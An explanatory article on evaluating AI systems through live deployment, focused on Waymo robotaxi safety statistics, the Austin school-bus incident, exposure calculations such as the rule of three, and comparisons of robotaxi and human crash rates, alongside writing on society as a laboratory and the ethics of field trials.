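# Testing AI on live cities and platforms: which safety failures deployment reveals and which it misses

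## What it means to evaluate an AI system by deploying it

Evaluating an AI system by deploying it means judging it by what it does in ordinary use, among the people it affects, as well as by its results in earlier tests. Companies and public authorities rely largely on this method to evaluate robotaxis (driverless taxis), the algorithms that rank social media posts, chatbots, and street cameras that compare passing faces with a police list. Mollen (2025) calls the practice "real-world research" in *Prototype Ethics*, a doctoral thesis on the ethics of such trials. The usual reason for it is that a laboratory cannot reproduce much of what happens where people will use the system.

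The robotaxi company Waymo (2020) described its simulator in a safety report. Engineers build a virtual copy of a junction, with the same lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, and run the driving software through it thousands of times. They then change the speed of the oncoming cars or the timing of the lights, and add pedestrians and joggers. Engineers can simulate a stopped school bus just as easily, and a car passes the test if it stays put in every variation. In November 2025 Waymo sent its fleet a correction to how its cars behave around stopped school buses. The company told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that it had done so after "successful validation" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

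On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside came upon a school bus in Austin, Texas. Children were boarding, and the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car correctly stopped, then sent a remote assistant the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A scenario test of the driving software alone could not have revealed the assistant's error, because such a test doesn't include the remote assistant.

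### Forms of live testing

People who run trials use terms loosely, and the same project may be called a "living lab", "testbed" or "field experiment" depending on who funds it. Six terms are enough to describe most trials.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed test | Any test away from the public: simulation, test track, laboratory benchmark or staff-only use | Waymo stages people jumping out of canvas bags beside a car on a private track |
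| Pilot | A deployment limited in place or time, which its organisers describe as a trial | A city tries mood-altering street lights in one nightlife street |
| Staged rollout | Releasing a system or update to a small share of users or vehicles first, then to more if nothing goes wrong | Waymo updates a few cars, watches them, and then updates the rest |
| A/B test | A live experiment in which the operator randomly gives users one of two versions and compares the results | A social network might show half of a random sample of users a new ranking of posts |
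| Holdout | A group that stays on the old version for a long time, so that the operator can measure slow effects of the new one | The same network might leave one user in a hundred on the old ranking for a year |
| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised scheme in which an authority lets a firm try a product under agreed conditions | A health authority might let a firm offer a diagnostic chatbot in two clinics, with monthly reports |

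A regulatory sandbox is an arrangement between a firm and an authority in which the product may well reach real customers. The name is misleading because it suggests a closed test.

A staged rollout is also weaker evidence than it looks. It usefully limits how many people a bad update can hurt, but the early group is seldom a fair sample of everyone else. In the procedure Waymo described in 2020, for example, new software went first to a few vehicles carrying the company's most experienced test drivers, typically on the private track. An A/B test assigns versions at random to avoid this problem.

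### What a closed test leaves out

A closed test covers only the kinds of events that somebody thought to include, even when the list is very long. Waymo takes its test situations from its own driving, crash databases and a federal list of 37 pre-crash scenarios, and its engineers also invent scenes that no car has encountered.

The classic example comes from nuclear power. *Society as a laboratory* (Krohn and Weyer, 1994) recounts how someone's handling of a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry reactor in 1975. The official Reactor Safety Study of the year before had not considered that burning cable insulation could start a major accident, or that someone might use a candle to look for leaks. When engineers later ran simulations that assumed candlelight might be dangerous, they found deficiencies in almost all American reactors. Simulation could therefore find the weakness once somebody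 knew to look for it. Clifford Beck, an official at the US Atomic Energy Commission, had recognized ten years earlier that nobody can calculate the probability of an accident without first assuming the conditions in which it happens, and that no calculation can determine which conditions to assume.

Closed tests also leave out how people behave around a deployed system. On a test track, the pedestrians are staff following a script. On a street, drivers may learn that a robotaxi always gives way and begin to cut in front of it, and users of a chatbot may share wordings that get past its refusals. The behaviour of the people who operate a system matters just as much. The sociologists Krohn and Weyer discuss Aegis, a defence system on US Navy ships. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's data tapes showed the aircraft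 climbing, but its combat information centre had reported it descending. Investigators blamed human error. Krohn and Weyer reply that the designers also erred, by fitting the machine poorly to its crew, and that the designers had no reliable data on how crews and the machine behave together under realistic conditions.

Deployment also tests many copies of a system in the same environment. A simulator can run thousands of copies of a car, but if each has its own virtual street, they never block the same junction or wait for the same remote assistant. Deployed copies share streets and remote assistants, as well as faults. Waymo reported in its recall filing to NHTSA that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the school-bus defect.

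Laboratory tests also miss effects that take a long time to appear. In 1948, when the insecticide DDT had only just come into use, the American Medical Association warned that its chronic effects were "entirely unexplored". Researchers gradually found that DDT builds up in fat tissue and passes from mothers to newborn children, and that insects evolve resistance to it. As Krohn and Weyer argue, a laboratory could not have settled such questions in advance, because nobody knew for certain what to look for or for how long, and the study would have needed far more people than a laboratory can handle. A new way of ranking posts may raise the same difficulty if, over a year, it changes what people read or whom they trust.

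### What turns a deployment into an evaluation

Deploying a system evaluates it only if somebody states a question beforehand that could have a bad answer, and also arranges a comparison. At the bus stop in Austin, five other passenger vehicles drove past the same stopped bus as the Waymo car, according to the NTSB, so the incident alone cannot show whether Waymo's cars are worse than the traffic around them.

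Records of failures can be hard to get. Bus drivers in Austin had reported nothing about Waymo to the school district. The district's police found the violations only when they reviewed video from cameras on the buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A district without bus cameras would not have had this video.

Finally, someone has to be able to stop the deployment. Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

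Krohn and Weyer use similar criteria for what counts as an experiment. They require hypotheses about future events, a situation that lets researchers vary conditions and observe the effects, and an organised research process with ties to scientific institutions. Where that process is missing, they prefer the term "hazardous evolutionary changes". They include the power to stop in their description of the laboratory, where work must be reversible, interruptible or too small in its effects to matter, but they don't list it as a criterion for an experiment.

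Many deployments called pilots fall short as evaluations. A city that installs a system for six months without deciding what it wants to find out, and then buys it, has not evaluated it. Mollen finds that real-world research has spread through streets, shops, homes and online platforms, largely without ethical guidelines or independent oversight. Even a good record achieves little if nobody acts on it. In 1957 the German firm Boehringer informed herbicide manufacturers around the world that their product contained dioxin, a potent poison, and that a modified process greatly reduced it. According to Krohn and Weyer, the American manufacturer Dow filed the letter and forgot it, and production by the old process kept growing.

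A deployment can provide good evidence and still be indefensible. Between 1963 and 1965, researchers funded by the Atomic Energy Commission exposed people in Idaho to radioactive iodine, some of them through milk from cows on a contaminated pasture. The researchers had a clear question, measured carefully, and revised the design from one test to the next. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) adapts principles from medical ethics to judge whether a live test is acceptable.

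### Society as a laboratory

Krohn and Weyer use these cases to develop their main idea, that modern societies increasingly serve as laboratories. Researchers in a laboratory can fail repeatedly because the consequences are contained, and this tolerance of error is a large part of why science moves quickly. But researchers can answer some questions about a technology only by putting it into use. Those who introduce such a technology usually present it as the application of verified knowledge, although its introduction is also the test, and the consequences are no longer contained. *Gesellschaft als Labor*, an earlier paper by Krohn and Weyer in German, describes the result as a shift of risk to society, which takes on the dangers of mistaken theories and failed experiments and cannot undo them afterwards.

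In 1980, David Collingridge described a timing problem with learning from use, which van de Poel takes as his starting point. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects on society. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is hard. This is called Collingridge's dilemma, or the control dilemma. One response is to try to foresee more. Another is to introduce the technology in small steps and watch what happens, an approach with roots in Karl Popper's case for piecemeal reform and Charles Lindblom's for trial and error. Collingridge himself favoured small, flexible steps, and a staged rollout applies much the same idea to software.

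Operators can update every copy of their software remotely, but this eases the dilemma only if the updates work. Waymo updated all its affected cars in under two weeks. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had worked, because most of the school-bus violations had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

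Frequent updates also make old evidence less relevant. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman points out that Waymo drove most of its more than 100 million miles on earlier versions of its software, and questions how well those miles predict the current version's behaviour. Koopman is an engineer with about 30 years in autonomous vehicle safety and a severe critic of the company. Much presumably carries over from one version to the next, but old miles cannot rule out a regression, a fault that an update introduces into behaviour that used to be correct.

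Some philosophers of technology doubt that a deployment counts as an experiment. They argue that a laboratory experimenter stands outside the thing she studies. She sets it up, controls the conditions, decides when to begin and end, and does not alter it in between. A robotaxi service includes traffic law, remote assistants, passengers and other drivers as well as cars, and it depends on all of them to work. The operating company is only one participant. It can write a protocol for its remote assistants but cannot guarantee their answers, and lawmakers or a school district may change the conditions of the service during the trial. It is also unclear where the system ends, for example whether it includes the camera on a bus. On this view, nobody has an experimenter's control, and the assurance that someone can always stop the trial may be false. If the company also redesigns the system during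 the trial, it becomes unclear what anyone has learned, and about which system.

One reply is to stop using the laboratory as the model. *Society as experiment*, a sociology paper, takes this position, as does the environmental sociologist Matthias Gross. Gross sees an experiment in society as a cautious, closely observed venture that people set up in order to be surprised and to learn from it. He would allow one only if there is no other responsible way to get the knowledge, the hazards stay contained, and the public supports the work as a fellow experimenter.

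That justifies the word "experiment" more than it answers the objection, since containing the hazards requires the control that is in doubt. But control varies widely between forms of live testing. A company that runs an A/B test on a news feed assigns the versions at random, can hold both fixed for a fortnight and can switch the new one off, which is fairly close to laboratory conditions. A robotaxi service or a police camera in a public square allows much less control. In those cases, the objection most weakens confident causal claims and promises to stop the test. It applies less to counting failures and comparing them with a fair baseline, which anyone with access to the data can do without controlling anything.

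### Five kinds of failure

How much a live test can show depends heavily on the type of failure. Frequent failures appear within days of ordinary use. If a chatbot gets a medicine's dose wrong once in two hundred answers, a staged rollout to a few thousand users will reveal such errors, provided that somebody checks the answers.

Finding a rare failure takes far more exposure than finding a common one. Exposure is the amount of use in which the failure could have occurred, such as miles driven, conversations held or faces scanned. A closed test can reveal some rare failures sooner than deployment can, because testers can stage rare events, though only those that somebody has imagined. Waymo says that some of the scenes it stages on its track might take hundreds of thousands of miles to encounter on public roads.

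In a fleet-wide failure, many copies of one system fail together because they share software, data links or human support. Some of these failures happen only when many copies are running. For example, stopped cars may queue for the same few remote assistants, but a rollout to one car in a hundred will not produce that queue. A slow failure builds up over months, as the harm from DDT did over years. A six-week pilot ends too early to catch it, which is why evaluators use long holdouts.

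Deployment cannot reveal the remaining kind of failure because there is no ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer. If a police camera wrongly flags a passer-by as a wanted person, officers can stop the passer-by, check their name and discover the error. But when a wanted person walks past unflagged, officers have no reason to stop them, so the miss is never recorded, however long the deployment runs.

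## How much exposure it takes to see a failure

A rare failure may simply not happen during a trial, and a short calculation gives the odds. Let *r* be the failure rate, meaning the average number of failures per conversation, mile or scanned face. Let *n* be the exposure in the trial, counted in the same unit. Then *rn* is the number of failures to expect. If failures occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is exp(−*rn*), where exp(*x*) means the constant *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The chance of seeing at least one is the remainder:

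P(at least one failure) = 1 − exp(−*rn*)

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, and the company that makes it plans a first stage of 50,000 conversations. Then *rn* is 0.5, and the formula gives a 39% chance that the failure happens at least once. This leaves a 61% chance that the company goes on to the next stage without a single case. Raising the chance of at least one case to 95% would take 300,000 conversations. At ten million conversations a day, the same fault would produce about a hundred dangerous answers daily.

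Someone also has to notice the failure. If users report only one dangerous answer in ten, the rate of reported failures is one in a million, and the company has about a 5% chance of hearing about the fault during the first stage.

Counting miles also assumes that failures happen independently. If a power cut stops a thousand robotaxis together, the useful measure of exposure is the number of power cuts. A company could drive a hundred million miles and encounter only two or three.

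### What a clean record proves

A trial without failures limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but does not show that it is zero. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out satisfies exp(−*rn*) = 0.05, which gives *rn* = 2.996. After *n* trials with no failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 50,000 clean conversations, the chatbot's maker can rule out a rate above roughly one in 17,000, which is six times the true rate in the example.

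Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

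The figure depends on the human fatality rate, which changes over time. At the 1994 rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, about 173 million miles without a fatal crash would have been enough. The figure is also a minimum, because real cars will have some fatal crashes and their makers usually want to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock give larger figures for those cases.

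| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

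The 8.8 billion miles follow from how slowly precision improves. Random error shrinks, relative to the count, with the square root of the number of events, so an estimate good to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. For the bottom row, Kalra and Paddock use this formula:

*n* = *a* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *a*))²

Here *h* is the human death rate per mile and *a* is the car's, assumed to be 20% lower. The 1.645 limits the risk of announcing a nonexistent improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A tester who accepts a 50% chance can drop the 0.842 and needs only 5 billion miles. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, smaller improvements take many more miles to prove. A 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion.

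The formula fails for large improvements. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that it relies on the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. For a car with 90% fewer deaths, the formula gives about 70 million miles. That is too low, because even a car that never killed anyone would need 275 million. With the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts, the car needs 275 million miles if no one dies, about 435 million if there is one death and about 580 million if there are two.

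Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could drive such distances before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND minimum, but they did much of that driving while already operating as a commercial taxi service. The fleet has also been in fatal crashes, so the zero-death calculation no longer applies.

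### What the fatal crashes can show

By September 2025, two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In San Francisco that January, a vehicle travelling at extreme speed hit another, which ran into the back of an empty Waymo car stopped in traffic, according to Waymo's statement to NBC Bay Area. In Tempe, Arizona, in September, a Waymo car was slowing to turn right when a motorcyclist ran into its rear corner and fell. A passing car then hit the rider and drove off, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA.

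Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes with injuries or airbag deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, and mentions no death other than the one in Tempe. In August 2026, once the period covered by the 271.3 million miles had ended, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

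Even statistics based on the two earlier deaths contradict each other. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reported a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a traffic safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo had then driven 127 million miles, about 64 million per death, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. On that measure, Waymo looks worse than the average driver.

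The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objects that Raifman's calculation compares different quantities. It uses miles per fatal crash involvement for Waymo, but total miles per death for everyone else. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there is one death per 200,000 miles of driving, but each car has driven only 100,000 miles per fatal crash involvement. When The Argument used involvement for both, human drivers came out at 56 million miles per involvement, slightly worse than Waymo. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash. Waymo's share is then a seventh of the San Francisco death and a third of the Tempe death, or 0.47 deaths in total. This gives Waymo about 270 million miles per death, compared with 80 million for human drivers.

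The Argument is right about the mismatch, but fixing it does not produce a reliable answer, because two fatal crashes are too few. By the standard 95% interval for a count of two, the true rate could be anywhere from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, and the human figure of one per 56 million is well inside that range. Even if Waymo's cars were in no further fatal crash up to June 2026, the range would run from one per 38 million miles to one per 1.1 billion. One more death, or one fewer, would change the headline comparison considerably. The crash descriptions are more informative, since the Waymo car did nothing that obviously caused the death in either crash.

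Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately and does not publish a death rate. When it was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver. Zipper reports that Koopman has since put the distance needed for a clear comparison at about 2 billion miles. Waymo (2026) reports just over 220 million miles driven by the end of March 2026, and its fleet now adds about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would reach 2 billion in eight or nine years, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

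### Judging by commoner harms

Waymo replies that there is no need to wait for deaths. A difference becomes clear sooner when the events are more frequent and the difference is large, and Waymo's example meets both conditions. Over 71.1 million miles, its cars were in 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed. At the human benchmark rate of 1.649 per million miles, there would have been about 117. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about 11 in either direction, so it cannot plausibly explain a gap of 83. If the benchmark is fair, those miles, about a quarter of Waymo's present total, were enough to show that its cars have fewer airbag crashes than human drivers.

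Whether this also settles the question for deaths depends on how closely deaths follow injuries. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, suspects that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier than comparable crashes with human drivers because fewer passengers will wear seat belts, according to Zipper. But Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. For deaths to reach the human rate, each Waymo injury crash would have to be more than five times as likely to kill someone as a human driver's. Lower seat belt use seems unlikely to have so large an effect, especially since most people seriously injured on city streets are pedestrians or motorcyclists, according to The Argument.

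Waymo also points to a simulation study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes that humans cause, but it cannot cover deaths that only a robotaxi would cause. It is therefore reasonable to expect a lower death rate than with human drivers, but Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to demonstrate one.

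### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the whole fleet drives the same way and that its driving never changes. Koopman questions the value of miles driven on old software, and told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent, that splitting the record would weaken the statistics, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking commonly pool data on systems from several manufacturers.

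Waymo's answer is a good defence of using the pooled figure to measure the service's record so far. The company acknowledges that the safety of next week's release is a separate question, and it relies on testing each release beforehand to answer it.

If a release stays in use for one month and the fleet drives 17 million miles without a death, the release's death rate could still be as high as about 18 per 100 million miles by the rule of three. That is some 16 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Injuries are more informative. At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a month brings about 11. A release that doubled the rate would bring about 23, a count that would rarely occur by chance at the present rate. A month of driving can therefore reveal a large, general deterioration, but it provides almost no information about the death rate.

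Since much of the system carries over, one compromise is to count each old mile as a fraction *w* of a new one. With 250 million old miles, 17 million new ones and a *w* of one half, the effective exposure is 142 million miles. Choosing *w* is difficult because it depends on what the engineers changed and which situations the change affects, and neither can be read from crash counts.

Outsiders can't easily sort incident reports by software release. Waymo's report to NHTSA on the Tempe crash lists the software as "5th Generation ADS, Version 10" (ADS stands for automated driving system). A report from February 2026 carries the same label, although Waymo changed how its whole fleet behaves around school buses between the two reports.

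### What an average hides

More driving makes the average crash rate more precise, but that average can still obscure a danger confined to rare situations. Suppose a situation accounts for a share *s* of all miles, and an update makes the cars *k* times as dangerous in it. If that situation was previously as risky as any other, the overall crash rate is multiplied by 1 + *s*(*k* − 1). If it accounts for one mile in a thousand and becomes 20 times as dangerous, the overall rate rises by 1.9%. In a fleet with 11 injury crashes a month, that is one extra crash about every five months. A regression that has not yet hurt anyone, such as driving past stopped school buses, may not affect the injury rate.

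The same dilution can hide harm to a small group of people. If a chatbot has no recorded failures in a million conversations, its maker can use the rule of three to put the overall failure rate below three in a million. But if only 2,000 of those conversations were with teenagers in crisis, the failure rate for that group could be as high as one in 670 by the same rule, because only their own conversations count as exposure.

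The remedy is to break the record down, for example by type of crash or by city, and Waymo publishes some of these breakdowns. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes includes a 96% reduction in collisions with other vehicles at intersections and a 48% reduction in front-to-rear collisions. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, but city results ranged from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin.

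The Austin sample was small, as usually happens when data is divided into groups. Checking twenty groups at the 95% level should also produce about one false alarm by chance, so it helps to name the groups of concern before looking at the results.

Reading the crash reports one by one can reveal patterns that nobody thought to tabulate. Understanding AI did this and found that most of Waymo's own apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025, one of its cars stopped in the right lane of a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, including this one.

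## Comparing robotaxi crash rates with human drivers

Robotaxi companies have to report scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police, so dividing reported crashes by miles gives a badly skewed comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, the full study behind the IIHS analysis, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 372 reported crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's cars seem to crash almost twice as often as people do. The researchers arrived at the IIHS figure of 68% fewer crashes than human drivers only after excluding crashes too slight for a reasonable person to report.

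Companies must report robotaxi crashes under the Standing General Order, which NHTSA issued in 2021 mainly to find defects. It covers crashes in which an automated driving system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. At first companies had to report any physical contact, and one reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold for property damage to roughly the level that states set for human drivers. But human drivers still fail to report many crashes that they should. According to IIHS, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are not reported to police.

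The order does not require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or none, so most evidence on robotaxi crash rates is about Waymo.

### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo starts by choosing crashes that both robotaxi and human-driver records are likely to contain: those that injured anyone, caused a serious injury or set off an airbag. It takes its own crash data from its federal reports. For serious-injury crashes, it also requests the police report and counts the crash if police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.

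The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a comparison. It then adjusts the benchmark rate in two ways.

The first correction is for injury crashes that drivers never report. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink only from 82% to 74%. The 32% estimate is national, though, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo does not apply this correction to airbag or serious-injury crashes.

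The second adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should face a benchmark of 4.8, because it spends more time on the dangerous streets. Waymo does this calculation with a grid of small map cells. For injury crashes, the benchmark is:

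benchmark = (1 / 0.68) × Σ *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven in cell *i*, and *h*ᵢ is the police-reported human rate there.

Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes for both its robotaxis and human drivers, which avoids the mismatch behind the dispute over fatal crashes. The choice makes a large difference, since American police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Waymo says it leaves out crashes like the one near the Golden Gate Bridge because police data omit vehicles that nothing touched.

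### The results to June 2026

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death over 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 expected from the human-driver benchmark. The table gives the expected and actual numbers for other outcomes. Some totals are calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes.

| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
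| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Any injury: vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury: single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Any injury: pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Any injury: cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Any injury: motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Any injury: front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

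The gap is too wide to be due to chance, even with only three serious crashes. The usual 95% interval for a count of three runs from about one to nine, and nine serious crashes would still be 84% fewer than expected. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" while it waits for the police report, so the count may rise a little.

Robotaxis' main weakness is rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of their remaining injury crashes. In most of these, another vehicle hits the robotaxi from behind. Teoh and colleagues found only two reportable two-vehicle crashes in which a driverless Waymo hit the car in front, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. They found 13 in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, a rate 40% below that of human drivers, though this difference could be due to chance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more severe rear-end crashes of all driverless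 operators. It found that robotaxis hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers.

A robotaxi that brakes abruptly could make other drivers more likely to hit it. Jang saw no sign of this, but checked only whether the robotaxi was stationary at impact, which is a weak test of sudden braking. The better evidence is that other drivers don't seem to hit Waymo's cars more often than they hit each other.

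The method has been peer reviewed, and earlier results are similar. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, but warned against reading much into their comparison of minor crashes because the human figures were so uncertain. Waymo's mileage has grown almost fortyfold since that paper, and its advantage in injury crashes has barely changed. A second paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval from 87% to 99%, and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

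### Checks from outside the company

Waymo's staff wrote both papers, and critics have asked for more independent evaluations, according to Quartz. Waymo replies that the crash reports are federal records and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis.

The IIHS study is the best outside check so far because it adjusts the robotaxi count for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo raises the human count to include them. Teoh and colleagues read the written account of each robotaxi crash and kept only those that a reasonable person would or might have reported, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. This left 159 of 736 crashes across all companies, 64 of them involving Waymo's driverless cars. Those cars' rate of injury crashes was 81% below that of human drivers, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

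The study still depends on Waymo for the mileage, but Waymo would need to have overstated its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate equal to the human one. The written crash accounts are a more realistic worry, because the companies write them. Jang used a language model to classify, from these accounts, which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the robotaxi struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's classifications matched in only seven of them.

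People reading crash reports may be swayed too. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged too minor to report, the federal data recorded police involvement in 16%. If that share holds for Waymo's driverless cars, the count should include about 49 more crashes. Adding all of them would leave Waymo's overall crash rate about 44% below the human rate, instead of 68%.

The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes. The gap narrows when both figures refer to injuries, which were 76% lower in the IIHS data. Most of the remaining gap comes from the benchmarks for human drivers. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS's is 1.27. The underreporting correction explains a factor of about 1.5 in that difference. IIHS also used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo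 used the city and gave extra weight to the streets its taxis use most.

Waymo's choice better matches the driving its cars do, but it makes the percentage depend more on how accurately the local human rate is known. Across its five cities, Waymo's injury rate varies only between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Most of the variation in the percentage between cities therefore comes from differences in human crash rates.

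### Objections to the human benchmark

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver would be. Waymo says that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober people drive. Both points are fair, but neither shows how Waymo compares with a good driver. A rough limit comes from removing bad drivers' crashes from the benchmark but keeping all their miles, which makes the remaining drivers look safer than they are. Even then, bad drivers would have to cause 82% of human injury crashes for the rest to match Waymo. A comparison with professional taxi drivers would be more useful, since robotaxis replace them, but Waymo says that no suitable public data exist.

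Weather limits where the results apply more than it biases them. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, so neither side of the comparison includes it, and the results cannot predict how the cars would do in a Minneapolis winter. Time of day could bias the comparison, because crashes are more frequent late at night and the human mileage data are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers. That could mean that the taxis work more at night or that they drive less well in the dark, and it is impossible to tell which without mileage by hour.

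Others object that the figures ignore fault. This mostly makes Waymo's record look worse, because its total includes crashes in which another driver hit a waiting robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in ten of the 64 crashes. Liability insurance claims come closer to measuring fault. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment.

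A subtler problem is that empty cars have no occupants to injure, and about half of the Waymos in the reportable crashes were empty. In Jang's data, 14% of crashes with an empty robotaxi injured someone, compared with 44% of crashes with passengers aboard. If all of Waymo's crashes had been as harmful as those with passengers, its injury rate would be roughly 1.6 times as high, which is still about 72% below the benchmark. Waymo also points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

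Empty driving makes a robotaxi's crash rate per mile lower than its rate per passenger mile, because empty miles count as exposure even though they transport nobody. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, it would have about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger, which is 64% below the human rate per mile.

### Tesla in Austin

Tesla's robotaxi crash count is hard to compare with human crash rates because the company did not publish the matching mileage. Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor. It reported 14 crashes in roughly the first eight months, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Journalists inferred that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles in that time.

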